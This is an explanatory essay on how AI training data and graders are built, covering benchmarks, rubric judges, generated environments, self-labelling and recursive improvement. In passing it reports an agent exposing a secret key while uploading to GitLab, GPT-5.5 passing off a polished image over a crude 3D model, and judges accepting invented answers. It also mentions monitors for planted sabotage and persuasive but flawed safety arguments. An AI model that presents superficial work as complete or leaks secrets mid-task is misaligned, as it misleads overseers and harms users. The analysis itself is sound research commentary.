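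Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on about a third of the tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of short desktop tasks, the smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. Both models first imitated successful recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the smaller one scored only about 53% after that step, so its gain came during RL. The result doesn't isolate the value of the copied websites, because the training set also included desktop programs and the smaller model improved most on spreadsheets, a code editor and tasks that combine several programs.

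On short tasks, models' computer use no longer lags far behind their coding. Jackson's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on the original OSWorld in October 2024. On OSWorld-Verified, heise online's *GPT-5.4* gives scores of 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 passed the human reference score of 72.4% in March 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85%, according to a table from R&D World (2026). It also solved 95% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

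*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first version. In one task, an agent filing an expense claim must follow a written policy, match receipts in an email account to charges on a bank website, find an employee's details in an earlier claim, and revise the claim when a new email arrives halfway through. The developers built their own copies of 31 web services for the benchmark because real sites change their layout and block bots.

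The best agent in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. In the paper's comparison by task length, no agent completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Scores have risen quickly since then. The tracking site Steel.dev lists a score of 31.4% of tasks completed for Claude Opus 5, from a run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's developers. It also lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run.

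In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* solved 97.6% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath but earned 72.6% partial credit on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without the internet. If Astra resembles the agents above, it fully completed far fewer than 72.6% of them. Computer use therefore still lags behind mathematics. The evidence that it lags behind programming is weaker, because Astra scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a hard test of command-line work. Much of the apparent gap between computer use and programming depends on which tests people compare.

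According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents still fail on long tasks because they forget instructions, miss messages that arrive during the task, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final check. Few of these failures come from clicking the wrong button. Agents do worst when they must find information that the instructions don't mention, keep track of many items, or reconcile conflicting records. Copied websites solve the problem of repetition, but they help with these failures only if the practice tasks also contain scattered and changing information. Writing such tasks is harder than copying a website. In *OSWorld 2.0*, tasks proposed by a language model tended to string together unrelated operations and use unrealistic files, and people wrote about 90% of the final set.

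Checking the result can also miss harm done along the way. In the OSWorld tests, an agent successfully uploaded a project to GitLab but exposed a secret key stored in one of its files. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their graders, which check only the final state and so cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of steps that produces the same result.

### Paid work and literary analysis

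Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell training data, blames the uneven performance of language models on a lack of such data. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* quotes his claim that most work is "highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment". Ho adds that recording a good worker doesn't solve the problem, because one successful path gives no information about the alternatives.

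Suppose a salesperson offers a 10% discount and wins a contract. A model can imitate a recording of the sale, but nobody knows whether the client would have signed without the discount or rejected a smaller one. Reinforcement learning needs those other outcomes to distinguish good decisions from harmless or lucky ones. In software repair, it can get them by running the tests on every alternative fix.

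Ho expects AI laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data, and he would benefit if they did. His first products are data for everyday laboratory work and for analysing biological datasets, a task at which he estimates current models succeed about 30% of the time. These plans suggest that parts of many jobs can be turned into training tasks if someone pays for it, which is a weaker claim than that most work cannot be graded.

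Results from freelance work support the weaker claim. The Remote Labor Index consists of real commissions, including product models, animations and floor plans. Human evaluators grade the AI's work by comparing it with what a paid professional delivered, which is slow and costs money. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index was released and on 15.8% within eight months. The projects are also easier to grade than most office work, because a freelancer's client has to specify the assignment in a brief and a set of files.

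The main difficulty in training literary judgement is grading, since the passage is on the page and questions about context or repetition hardly arise. For *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions about language and literature, each with an ideal answer. Six of these experts then graded the answers of 17 models.

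Post-training raised DeepSeek V3's score from 2.7% of the available marks to 40.5%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 72.3%. Across all the models, the average score was 45.3% on questions about logic, 36.9% on questions about literature and texts, and 25.4% on questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording. One question presented Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot, and none of the 17 models adequately explained how the new style changed its meaning.

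Foster and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence that post-training adds linguistic skills "piecemeal", without producing a general ability that extends to other kinds of analysis. The scores are consistent with that interpretation but do not test it, because nobody trained a model on one skill and then measured another, and outsiders don't know what the post-training data contained. Some categories may have harder questions than others. The base models' very low scores may also reflect how the testers asked the questions, since base models often do not answer a bare question.

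### Scoring guides and model judges

The main attempt to train models on work without an answer key is the method from the slide-making example, in which another model judges each answer against a rubric. A program then adds up the points. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

A developer can use R as the reward in RL, or use it to choose which recordings are good enough for supervised fine-tuning.

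Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft used rubrics to choose among recordings of GPT-5.4 attempting tasks on websites while another model played the user. For each task on a live site, a group of model judges wrote a rubric and scored the attempt against it step by step. An attempt needed a score of at least 0.8 to pass. Separate checks rejected attempts that wasted steps or failed to ask the user for permission or missing details. On six copied applications, a program could instead compare the database before and after the attempt, and a model confirmed that the change matched the intended one.

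A Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the surviving recordings, completed 63.4% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that covers 136 popular websites. The team's previous model, Fara-7B, completed 34.1%. The 29.3-point gain cannot be attributed entirely to the rubrics, because the new model also had a newer, larger base, practice on copied applications, and a teacher that solved 83% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 67% for the old teacher.

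The 0.8 threshold can also let an attempt pass when it fails an essential criterion. If five criteria have equal weight, an attempt that meets four passes, even if the fifth was to book the right date. Rubric writers can give essential criteria more weight, but they have to know in advance which ones are essential.

Judges make two kinds of mistake that matter for training. They accept confident inventions, and they accept work they have not properly inspected. Foster and colleagues give an example of the first kind, a question in which Jane asks Rob where he got "this number", meaning a gardener's telephone number. He answers as if she meant his shirt, since "number" can also mean a striking piece of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B explained the joke by inventing a vinyl record and a track number. Qwen3 14B, one of two model judges, gave this answer full marks, although it had been given the correct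 explanation. The stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the answer zero.

The Center for AI Safety illustrates the risk of poor inspection with a freelance project to redesign a bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open and examine the 3D file, which requires skill at computer use. A judge without that skill cannot reliably grade work that depends on it.

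The Center built a judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until its average score for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' score. The judge then gave two newer models scores that were far too high.

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

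The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects. Even if it recognised every good one, at least 11.65 of those 17.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the accepted work, would have failed with the human evaluators. Training on such scores would mostly reinforce work that only looks finished.

A judge's mistakes do more harm when successes are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones. About 2% of the accepted attempts are bad if the model succeeds 83% of the time, but almost half are bad if it succeeds 10% of the time. A judge that works well for a strong teacher on familiar tasks can therefore fail on tasks the model can barely do, where training would be most useful. Wang and colleagues wrote their graders as programs, citing earlier work on computer use in which a model judge's false acceptances destabilised RL.

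Model judges do better at ranking models. The freelance judge put models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90), and Sol's ranking of the 17 models in Foster and colleagues' test almost matched the experts' (0.99). But RL requires a judge that can rank several attempts by one model at the same task, where the differences are smaller and errors do not average out. On individual questions, the correlation between Sol's scores and the experts' was only 0.62. Some of the disagreement arose because Sol and the experts graded different answers, so the correlation could be higher for identical answers.

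Developers can limit the damage from a model judge's mistakes by giving it less to decide. OSWorld used model judges for only 11.5% of the total score, replaced open-ended grading with yes-or-no questions, and tested each judge on correct answers and on wrong ones that resembled them. This works for checking whether an edited picture meets a specification, but it helps less with a novel or a business strategy, because yes-or-no questions can miss what makes one good.

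### Does skill carry over from gradable work?

If skills transfer widely enough between tasks, developers don't need a grader for every kind of work. Dwarkesh Patel describes this as the labs' main research bet. They train models on millions of checkable tasks and hope the models learn general habits, such as making plans and recovering from mistakes, that they can apply to running a company or advising a politician.

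Some skill carries over to similar work. Wang and colleagues trained two models on copied applications, and both also improved on WebArena, a benchmark built on different websites. The smaller model gained 3.7 points, about half its gain on OSWorld-Verified, and the larger gained 2.0, about a fifth of its gain there. Much of the improvement therefore did not carry over, even to other gradable work on a computer.

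A newer model provides evidence that skill can transfer further, from writing code to something as different as controlling a robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It improved even on tasks it was not explicitly trained on, and it outperformed most AI systems built to control robots. But a simulated robot is also easy to grade and reset, so the result does not show that skill transfers to tasks without those properties.

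OpenAI's figures show that Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by much more on some tests than on others. Scores rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems and from 22.4% to 64.6% on command-line scientific work, but only from 47.4% to 50.0% on OpenAI's design tasks and from 60.5% to 63.4% on a medical test graded by a model. If mathematical and scientific skill carried over strongly, larger gains in design and medicine would be likely. However, scores rose by only 1.4 points on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and from 18.1% to 41.4% on a test of business workflows, so whether work is gradable does not fully explain the size of the gains.

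Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, argues that recent models are becoming more specialised. He says programming and mathematics keep improving because RL has clear rewards there, while language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He is only about 40% confident in this.

Laboratories also train some skills directly rather than relying on transfer alone. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company trained its November 2026 model to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of fields such as law and accounting. The model scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test of long professional projects. OpenAI evidently expected direct training to add something that general skill had not.

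Models also seem to handle much shorter tasks in AI companies' own work than METR's benchmark suggests. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on the benchmark, which measures tasks by how long they take a person. In the companies' work, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

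Naam attributes much of the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected. A program must be able to mark each task as passed or failed, so benchmarks leave out messy ones. If he is right, the gap measures how poorly skill carries over from tidy to messy tasks within the same field, since both sets involve technical work that current models are good at.

Some of the gap has other causes. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster, but dividing the estimates by ten would still leave them three to four times too long. The estimates are also extrapolated from a general capability score, while the longest task length on METR's chart in early 2026 was four hours. The company data therefore show that benchmark results overstate what models do reliably at work. They are weaker evidence about why, because neither company tested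 the same model on tidy and messy versions of one task.

On balance, skills learned from gradable tasks seem to carry over to other work, but less so as that work becomes less similar. Relying on this transfer could still succeed if training on gradable tasks becomes so extensive that even a small share of the benefit is enough. No published experiment tests this directly. A direct test would involve training a model only on gradable tasks, then having experts grade its work in fields left out of the training, without knowing which model produced it.

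### The order in which abilities arrive

The four properties predict that models should improve first at competition mathematics, followed by software repair, short computer tasks, long computer tasks, and work that depends on taste or on events in the outside world. Results in 2026 roughly follow this order. The best models have little room left to improve on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, score about 85% on short computer tasks, complete perhaps a third of the long ones, and match professionals on about a sixth of freelance projects. These tests differ in difficulty, so the scores alone do not establish the order.

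The length of a task is a poor guide to when a model will learn it. In the freelance projects, models did not succeed less often on work that takes professionals longer. They finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but still fail to transcribe music or test a game in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly. The order in which models learn abilities can also change when someone supplies a condition for training that was missing. For example, copies of applications let models practice computer use repeatedly. A simulated market could do the same for business, but a model trained there would learn to please simulated customers, so its skill would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

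Research tasks vary widely in how easily their results can be judged. It is clear whether an AI system has sped up a program or proved a theorem, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction it proposed was a good one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this distinction to AI safety in the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* Some safety research is experimental, such as testing whether a monitor catches sabotage that researchers have planted, and some is conceptual, such as judging whether an argument that a future system will be safe has overlooked something. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate, and therefore harder to automate safely.

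If so, AI could speed up the building of more capable systems before it can help much with the hardest questions about their safety. Results in coding and model training can be checked quickly, but a safety argument about a system more capable than any before it may be impossible to test until that system is in use, when a mistake could have serious consequences.

Some people reply that general skill should carry over, because good safety research draws on the same abilities as other research, including careful reasoning and experimental design. In their view, a model that has learned these abilities from mathematics and programming would not need a separate grader for safety. Carlsmith also thinks that automating experimental safety research could help with conceptual safety research.

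The reply is plausible for producing ideas, but it doesn't address how to choose among them. A model that writes excellent safety arguments may also write persuasive bad ones, and a reviewer can easily miss the difference, as the judge did when it gave full marks to an invented explanation of a joke. In mathematics, a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, whatever the model's intentions or habits. In conceptual safety research, people would have to decide how far to trust the model's judgement before they had a reliable way to test it.

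## Can models supply the missing training data themselves?

Models can already write practice tasks and build the software around them for a few cents per task. They can also label examples without human help if they already understand the concept. They are much less able to supply data for work whose results nobody can check. Learning from everyday use could fill part of that gap, but a model in use can't retry the same situation and often gets no clear feedback on its work. Researchers disagree about how fast AI would improve if better models kept building better data for their successors.

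### Generated tasks and environments

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys automated ways to build RL environments. It groups the environments written in code by what they are built from. Some are built from existing tasks, such as bug fixes on GitHub, and others from a real system, such as a website that a coding model copies. The least constrained methods, which the survey calls de novo synthesis, need only a few examples or none.

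Agent World Model is a de novo pipeline. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, gave GPT-5 a list of 100 popular websites and had it build 1,000 environments in these steps:

1. GPT-5 proposes new applications, such as a shop or a travel service. Filters remove near-duplicates and sites that people only read.
2. It writes ten tasks for each application. These tell the later steps what the software has to do.
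3. It designs a database and fills it with sample records, so that every task is possible from the start.
4. It writes the tools through which an agent reads and changes the database. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. For each task, it writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt. During training, GPT-5 reads this comparison together with a recording of the attempt and decides whether the agent succeeded.

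The pipeline runs the generated database and code and sends any errors back to GPT-5 to fix, up to five times. The whole process cost about $57 per 100 environments, or roughly 6 cents per task. AI developers pay $200 to $2,000 for most of the tasks they buy.

The cheap tasks have many faults. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments, it found bugs in 74% of them and judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete. In its own inspection, the team traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code did not handle and 14% to operations that broke the database's rules. About 4% of training attempts ran into an error in the environment.

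Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on 526 of the environments, then tested the models on three benchmarks built by other teams. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online services.

| Model | BFCLv3, before → after | τ²-bench, before → after | MCP-Universe, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
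| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

Variety mattered. Training the 4B model on only 10 environments made it much worse, while 100 environments helped and 526 helped more.

The gains were largest on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8B model improved by 26.7 points on simple tasks but only 1.1 points on hard ones. Before training, it had done worse on the simple tasks (53.6%) than on the medium ones (60.0%), so many of its early failures probably had little to do with difficulty. Training may have taught it to use the test's tool format, which would have elicited a skill it already had.

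GPT-5 was also far stronger than the models it helped to train. A developer of the strongest model needs to know whether a model can write useful tasks for a model as good as itself. Some evidence suggests it can. GPT-5.1 solved only 36% of the tasks GPT-5 had written, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63%. Of the tasks that needed more than ten tool calls, 69% were solved by neither model, though some of these were probably broken.

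Setting a task is often easier than solving it, so a model can set tasks that it cannot reliably solve. Li and colleagues describe two systems that exploit this. In CLI-Gym, agents break a working computer system, and the task is to repair it. In AgentSynth, a model builds a long task by generating and carrying out simple subtasks one at a time. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time can retry failed steps while building the task, but it would complete all ten without a failure only about 35% of the time.

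### Fitting the difficulty to the model

A generated task also has to suit the model that will train on it. Envs-FORGE, the system by Wu and colleagues that aims for a 50% pass rate, starts with 100 existing tasks and estimates the current model's pass rate on each from trial rollouts. It can then make a task harder, easier or just different, and keep the same skill or move to a neighbouring one.

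The system assumes that making a task harder lowers the pass rate by 25 points and making it easier raises it by 25. Moving to a neighbouring skill reduces either effect by about a third. If p is the predicted pass rate after a change, the change scores

F = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²)),

and the system picks the change with the highest score. One task, a script for processing log files, had a pass rate of about 75%. Making it harder should bring the rate to 50%, which scores almost 1, while leaving the difficulty alone scores 0.46. The system therefore added requirements such as unusual file names and a fixed output order.

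Another task required the agent to set up a live logging service and analyse its output, and the model never succeeded. The system replaced the service with fixed log files and kept the analysis. It predicted a 25% pass rate on the revised task, but this is a guess, because a model scores zero both on tasks slightly beyond its reach and on hopeless ones. Wu and colleagues describe the 25-point shifts as assumptions for ranking the options, not as measurements.

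Training on the 100 rewritten tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 73.4% to 77.1%. The best recipe that did not use the pass rate reached 75.8%. Generating new tasks therefore accounted for more of the improvement than choosing their difficulty, as it did on the command-line tests.

### When checking is easier than producing

Every generated task needs a grader, and a model can help most where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes many trials, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of such problems, then discard the answers that fail and train on the rest. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from July 2026, gives this ease of checking as the reason synthetic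 data works well in mathematics and programming.

Checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. Someone can write a program in an hour, but showing that it has no security flaw means considering every way an attacker might use it. A business plan may take a week to write and years to prove right. A model that checks its own work may also repeat its original mistake. If it has learned a tax rule incorrectly, it will write the wrong answer and then mark it correct, and generating a thousand more answers will not expose the error.

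To measure how much an independent check adds, Wang and colleagues trained the 8B model with three kinds of grader and compared its scores on BFCLv3. The score rose only slightly, from 53.8% before training to 55.5%, when GPT-5 judged only the recording of each attempt. It rose to 60.0% when only the program compared the databases, and to 65.9% when GPT-5 could use both the recording and the program's comparison.

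They also had GPT-5.1 judge 100 recordings five times each and found its verdicts 90.8% consistent. This shows that the judge is stable, but not that its verdicts are correct.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied what happens when the only available checker is less capable than the model it supervises. In their experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, they trained a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and tested whether the stronger model outperformed the weaker one. This setup stands in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves.

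A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern. Suppose the teacher labels solutions as right or wrong and gets a random 30% of the labels wrong. Judging solutions by whether they are correct then matches 70% of the labels, and no other simple rule is likely to match more. A student that can already tell good solutions from bad ones will probably learn to use that ability. If the teacher instead labels every long solution right and every short one wrong, judging by length matches all the labels, and the student may learn to do that.

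This also helps explain why the strong models in earlier experiments got worse when they imitated a weaker model's answers. Unlike a label, which gives only a verdict, a full answer also passes on the weaker model's methods and mistakes.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that weak-to-strong generalization can work even when training leaves the strong model's internal representations unchanged and fits only a linear readout. This suggests that the strong model already had the relevant knowledge, as the paper's theory assumes.

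Filtering out the teacher's mistakes improves the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is correct, and keeps only the labels predicted to be correct. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the remaining labels matched and sometimes exceeded students trained on correct labels. When each student became the teacher of a larger student, the gains accumulated. But the filter presumably has to learn from examples with known answers, so the method still depends on a reliable source of correct answers.

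### Labels from a model's own consistency

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a teacher. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a base model a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. It then searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I.

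Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and α is a weight. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled "true". Without this penalty, the search could get a high score by labelling every claim "true".

The search works as follows:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
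2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the current ones.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the result if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the result with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks over time, so the search becomes stricter.

The search can return to earlier claims and correct them, so a bad start does limited damage. Finally, the model trains on the labels.

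The table shows the percent accuracy of Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on labels from different sources. The first column is for models trained on correct labels, except in the helpfulness task, where each example's label is one person's judgement.

| Task | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
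| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The last task tests an ability that people mostly lack. Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so labels from people like them would have hidden what the model could do.

Wen and colleagues also compared the model's labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. The model's labels worked better, probably because even the wrong ones fit the model's understanding of the task. Since the method adds almost no outside information, this result is further evidence that the ability was latent.

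The method also worked on a much larger model. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a grader on the labelled pairs, and used that grader to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming. A grader that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the comparison depends on that grader's accuracy.

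ICM can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning those the task readily evokes. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When asked only which of two poems was better, the model matched this person's preference no more often than chance after ICM. The model can recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the task indicated that the word mattered. One sentence stating the preference would have supplied the missing information. People therefore still have to say what they want, even if they no longer have to label thousands of examples.

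*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why such methods work, and also applies it to power sampling and debates between models. A set of answers is coherent if the pretrained model can encode it in few bits. Preferring coherent answers helps avoid learning accidental patterns in a small dataset, much as preferring simple explanations does. According to this theory, the supervision comes from the human text used in pretraining, so only the final stage of the method is "unsupervised".

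### Where self-labelling fails

The most salient concept may be the wrong one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from labels on a much easier task. They tested them with Llama 3.1 base models, on data with features that earlier tests had mostly left out.

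In one test, the model had to choose between two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt included a statement that someone agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because they are less salient to the model than a person's opinion.

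In another experiment, the team asked whether political statements were true. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. A developer who trained on those labels to improve the model's fact-checking would instead strengthen its ability to identify who was speaking.

Training data may also contain few or no examples of rare dangers. Canavan and colleagues tried to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. Only a method trained on labelled comparisons of numbers exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

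The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. The study did not test fine-tuning with ICM or weak-to-strong training, although one of its prompting methods produces labels about as accurate as ICM's. Its most serious warning, which applies to all these methods, is that without correct labels, nobody will notice when a method fails.

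### The strongest model has no teacher to copy

Distillation avoids most of these difficulties when a better model exists. According to Transformer, the major companies routinely train small models on the outputs of their largest ones, and smaller companies can in effect multiply their computing power this way.

Imitation pulls a model towards its teacher, so it can't help the developer of the strongest model, who has no better teacher to use. A developer can collect the best work of several models with different strengths, but this stops helping once the new model is better than all of them at everything.

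The model can still learn from its own best answers, as it does in RL when a grader picks out its rare successes. Majority voting and search can also find better answers by using more compute on each one. These methods need either a reliable check or a problem on which the model's most common answer is right. Without either, new information has to come from outside the model, and its users are one possible source.

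### Learning from use

In the June 2026 essay that called for "grindable" tasks, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies waste their most valuable data. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and says this work does little to improve the model. Yet this work exposes the model to real assignments, its own mistakes on them, and the way particular organisations operate. Patel proposes updating models' weights from this experience, as an employee learns on the job.

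One obstacle is that GRPO needs repeated attempts at the same task, and nobody can reset the world between attempts. A model that has emailed a client can't undo that email and try a different one. The client's circumstances also change, so next month's email is a different task.

Feedback is often late, rare and hard to interpret. Suppose one sales pitch wins 10% of clients and another wins 12%. By the usual statistical standards, telling them apart takes about 3,800 attempts with each. A single company may not make that many in a decade. An AI company could pool results from thousands of customers, but only if the customers' situations were comparable and the customers agreed to share data that may be confidential.

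Asking users to rate the work gives faster feedback, but people approve of some wrong answers. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which training on human ratings made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

The model also has to store the lessons in its weights. It can use anything in its context, the text available to it as it works, but a context that grew with every user would become unmanageable. Patel thinks learning has to compress experience into something more general.

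Patel also describes the opposing view, that weight updates may be unnecessary. A model that could keep six months of work in its context might learn a job as a new employee does, without changing its weights. He doubts this, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that models can get worse when given longer contexts than they were trained on. Even if it worked, each copy of the model would have to learn the job separately, and its experience would not improve the next model.

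A more modest approach is to turn records of real use into practice tasks that a model can repeat, as the coding company Cursor does with its users' work. Software tasks can be reset for each attempt because a developer can save a copy of the code from before the model began, but this doesn't help when the important part of the situation was another person.

### Can better data speed itself up?

Models already produce much of their successors' training data. AI companies may use about 20% of their computing power to generate data, according to guesses reported by Transformer. Progress could accelerate if better models produce better data, which then trains still better models.

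Whether improvement levels off or speeds up depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. If the first round adds 10 points to a score and every later round adds half as much as the last, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each round adds more than the last, improvement speeds up until something else limits it. *Trust Functions* found gains that accumulated over a chain of students, but each student was a larger model. Wang and colleagues did not have their trained models build new environments and left that to future work.

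Li and colleagues warn that such a loop can also reinforce a model's biases. A model with an inaccurate picture of how accountants work will generate unrealistic accounting tasks, train on them, and then generate more like them.

In Transformer's article, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues for fast gains. AI research is a good place for the loop to start, because code can be checked and the experts already work at the AI companies. Automated researchers could then look for learning methods that need far less data. Davidson thinks they would find some quickly, because people show that such methods are possible. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. A system that learned that efficiently would need only a little human data to master each new field.

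In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that any speed-up would be gradual, because models can help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a new kind of high-quality environment, so a model would need to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours of work. He expected models to reach that level in about three years.

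Models have already done better than part of Greenblatt's 2025 forecast, which was that they would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves. In 2026, Agent World Model built 1,000 environments from a list of names, and the coding agents in CUA-Gym built 94 copies of web applications, with graders. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but Greenblatt's threshold is finishing tasks of about three working days with high reliability. Quality lags behind quantity, as the bugs in Agent World Model's environments show. People also still wrote about 90% of the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

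His argument for gradual change has held up better. Models took over the work of building environments piece by piece, starting with the parts a program can test. People still do much of the work of deciding what a realistic task looks like and whether its grader measures the right thing.

That remaining work can limit how much models speed up the whole process. Suppose experts do a fifth of the work on a task, and models make the other four-fifths 100 times faster. The task then takes 20.8% of the original time, so production is less than five times as fast. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that expertise is the main bottleneck. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, his company needs specialists in such attacks, and the number it can hire is limited. He has a commercial interest in the value of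 expert work, but his account matches what other environment builders have said.

Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues in the same article that missing data would slow even the automation of AI research. That research includes running huge computing clusters, coordinating many projects and producing chips, and much of the knowledge it requires exists only in people's heads. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting the first useful data would take months, and the first attempt to train on it would fail. He thinks such delays would add several years to a rapid takeoff.

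Reed also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new paradigms. AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics in 2026 weaken any general claim that models cannot find new ideas. They are weaker evidence against Reed's more specific doubt, because a proof can be checked as soon as it is written, while a new training method may need large experiments before anyone knows whether it works.

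The disagreement is about how much real-world data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. If a few dozen examples are enough, experts could supply them in weeks, and Davidson's fast loop becomes plausible. But if learning to run a company takes results from thousands of year-long projects, faster data generation cannot make those projects finish sooner.

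## Has progress come from stronger base models or from better training data?

Both have contributed, but at different times. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models became far more capable while its base models barely improved at predicting text, so most of the gain came from post-training and letting models reason for longer. In 2026 the base models improved quickly, and solutions to famous mathematical problems followed. Outsiders can't tell how much the base models contributed to that progress, because post-training probably changed too. The two explanations also overlap, since better data may have improved the base models.

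### What log-perplexity measures

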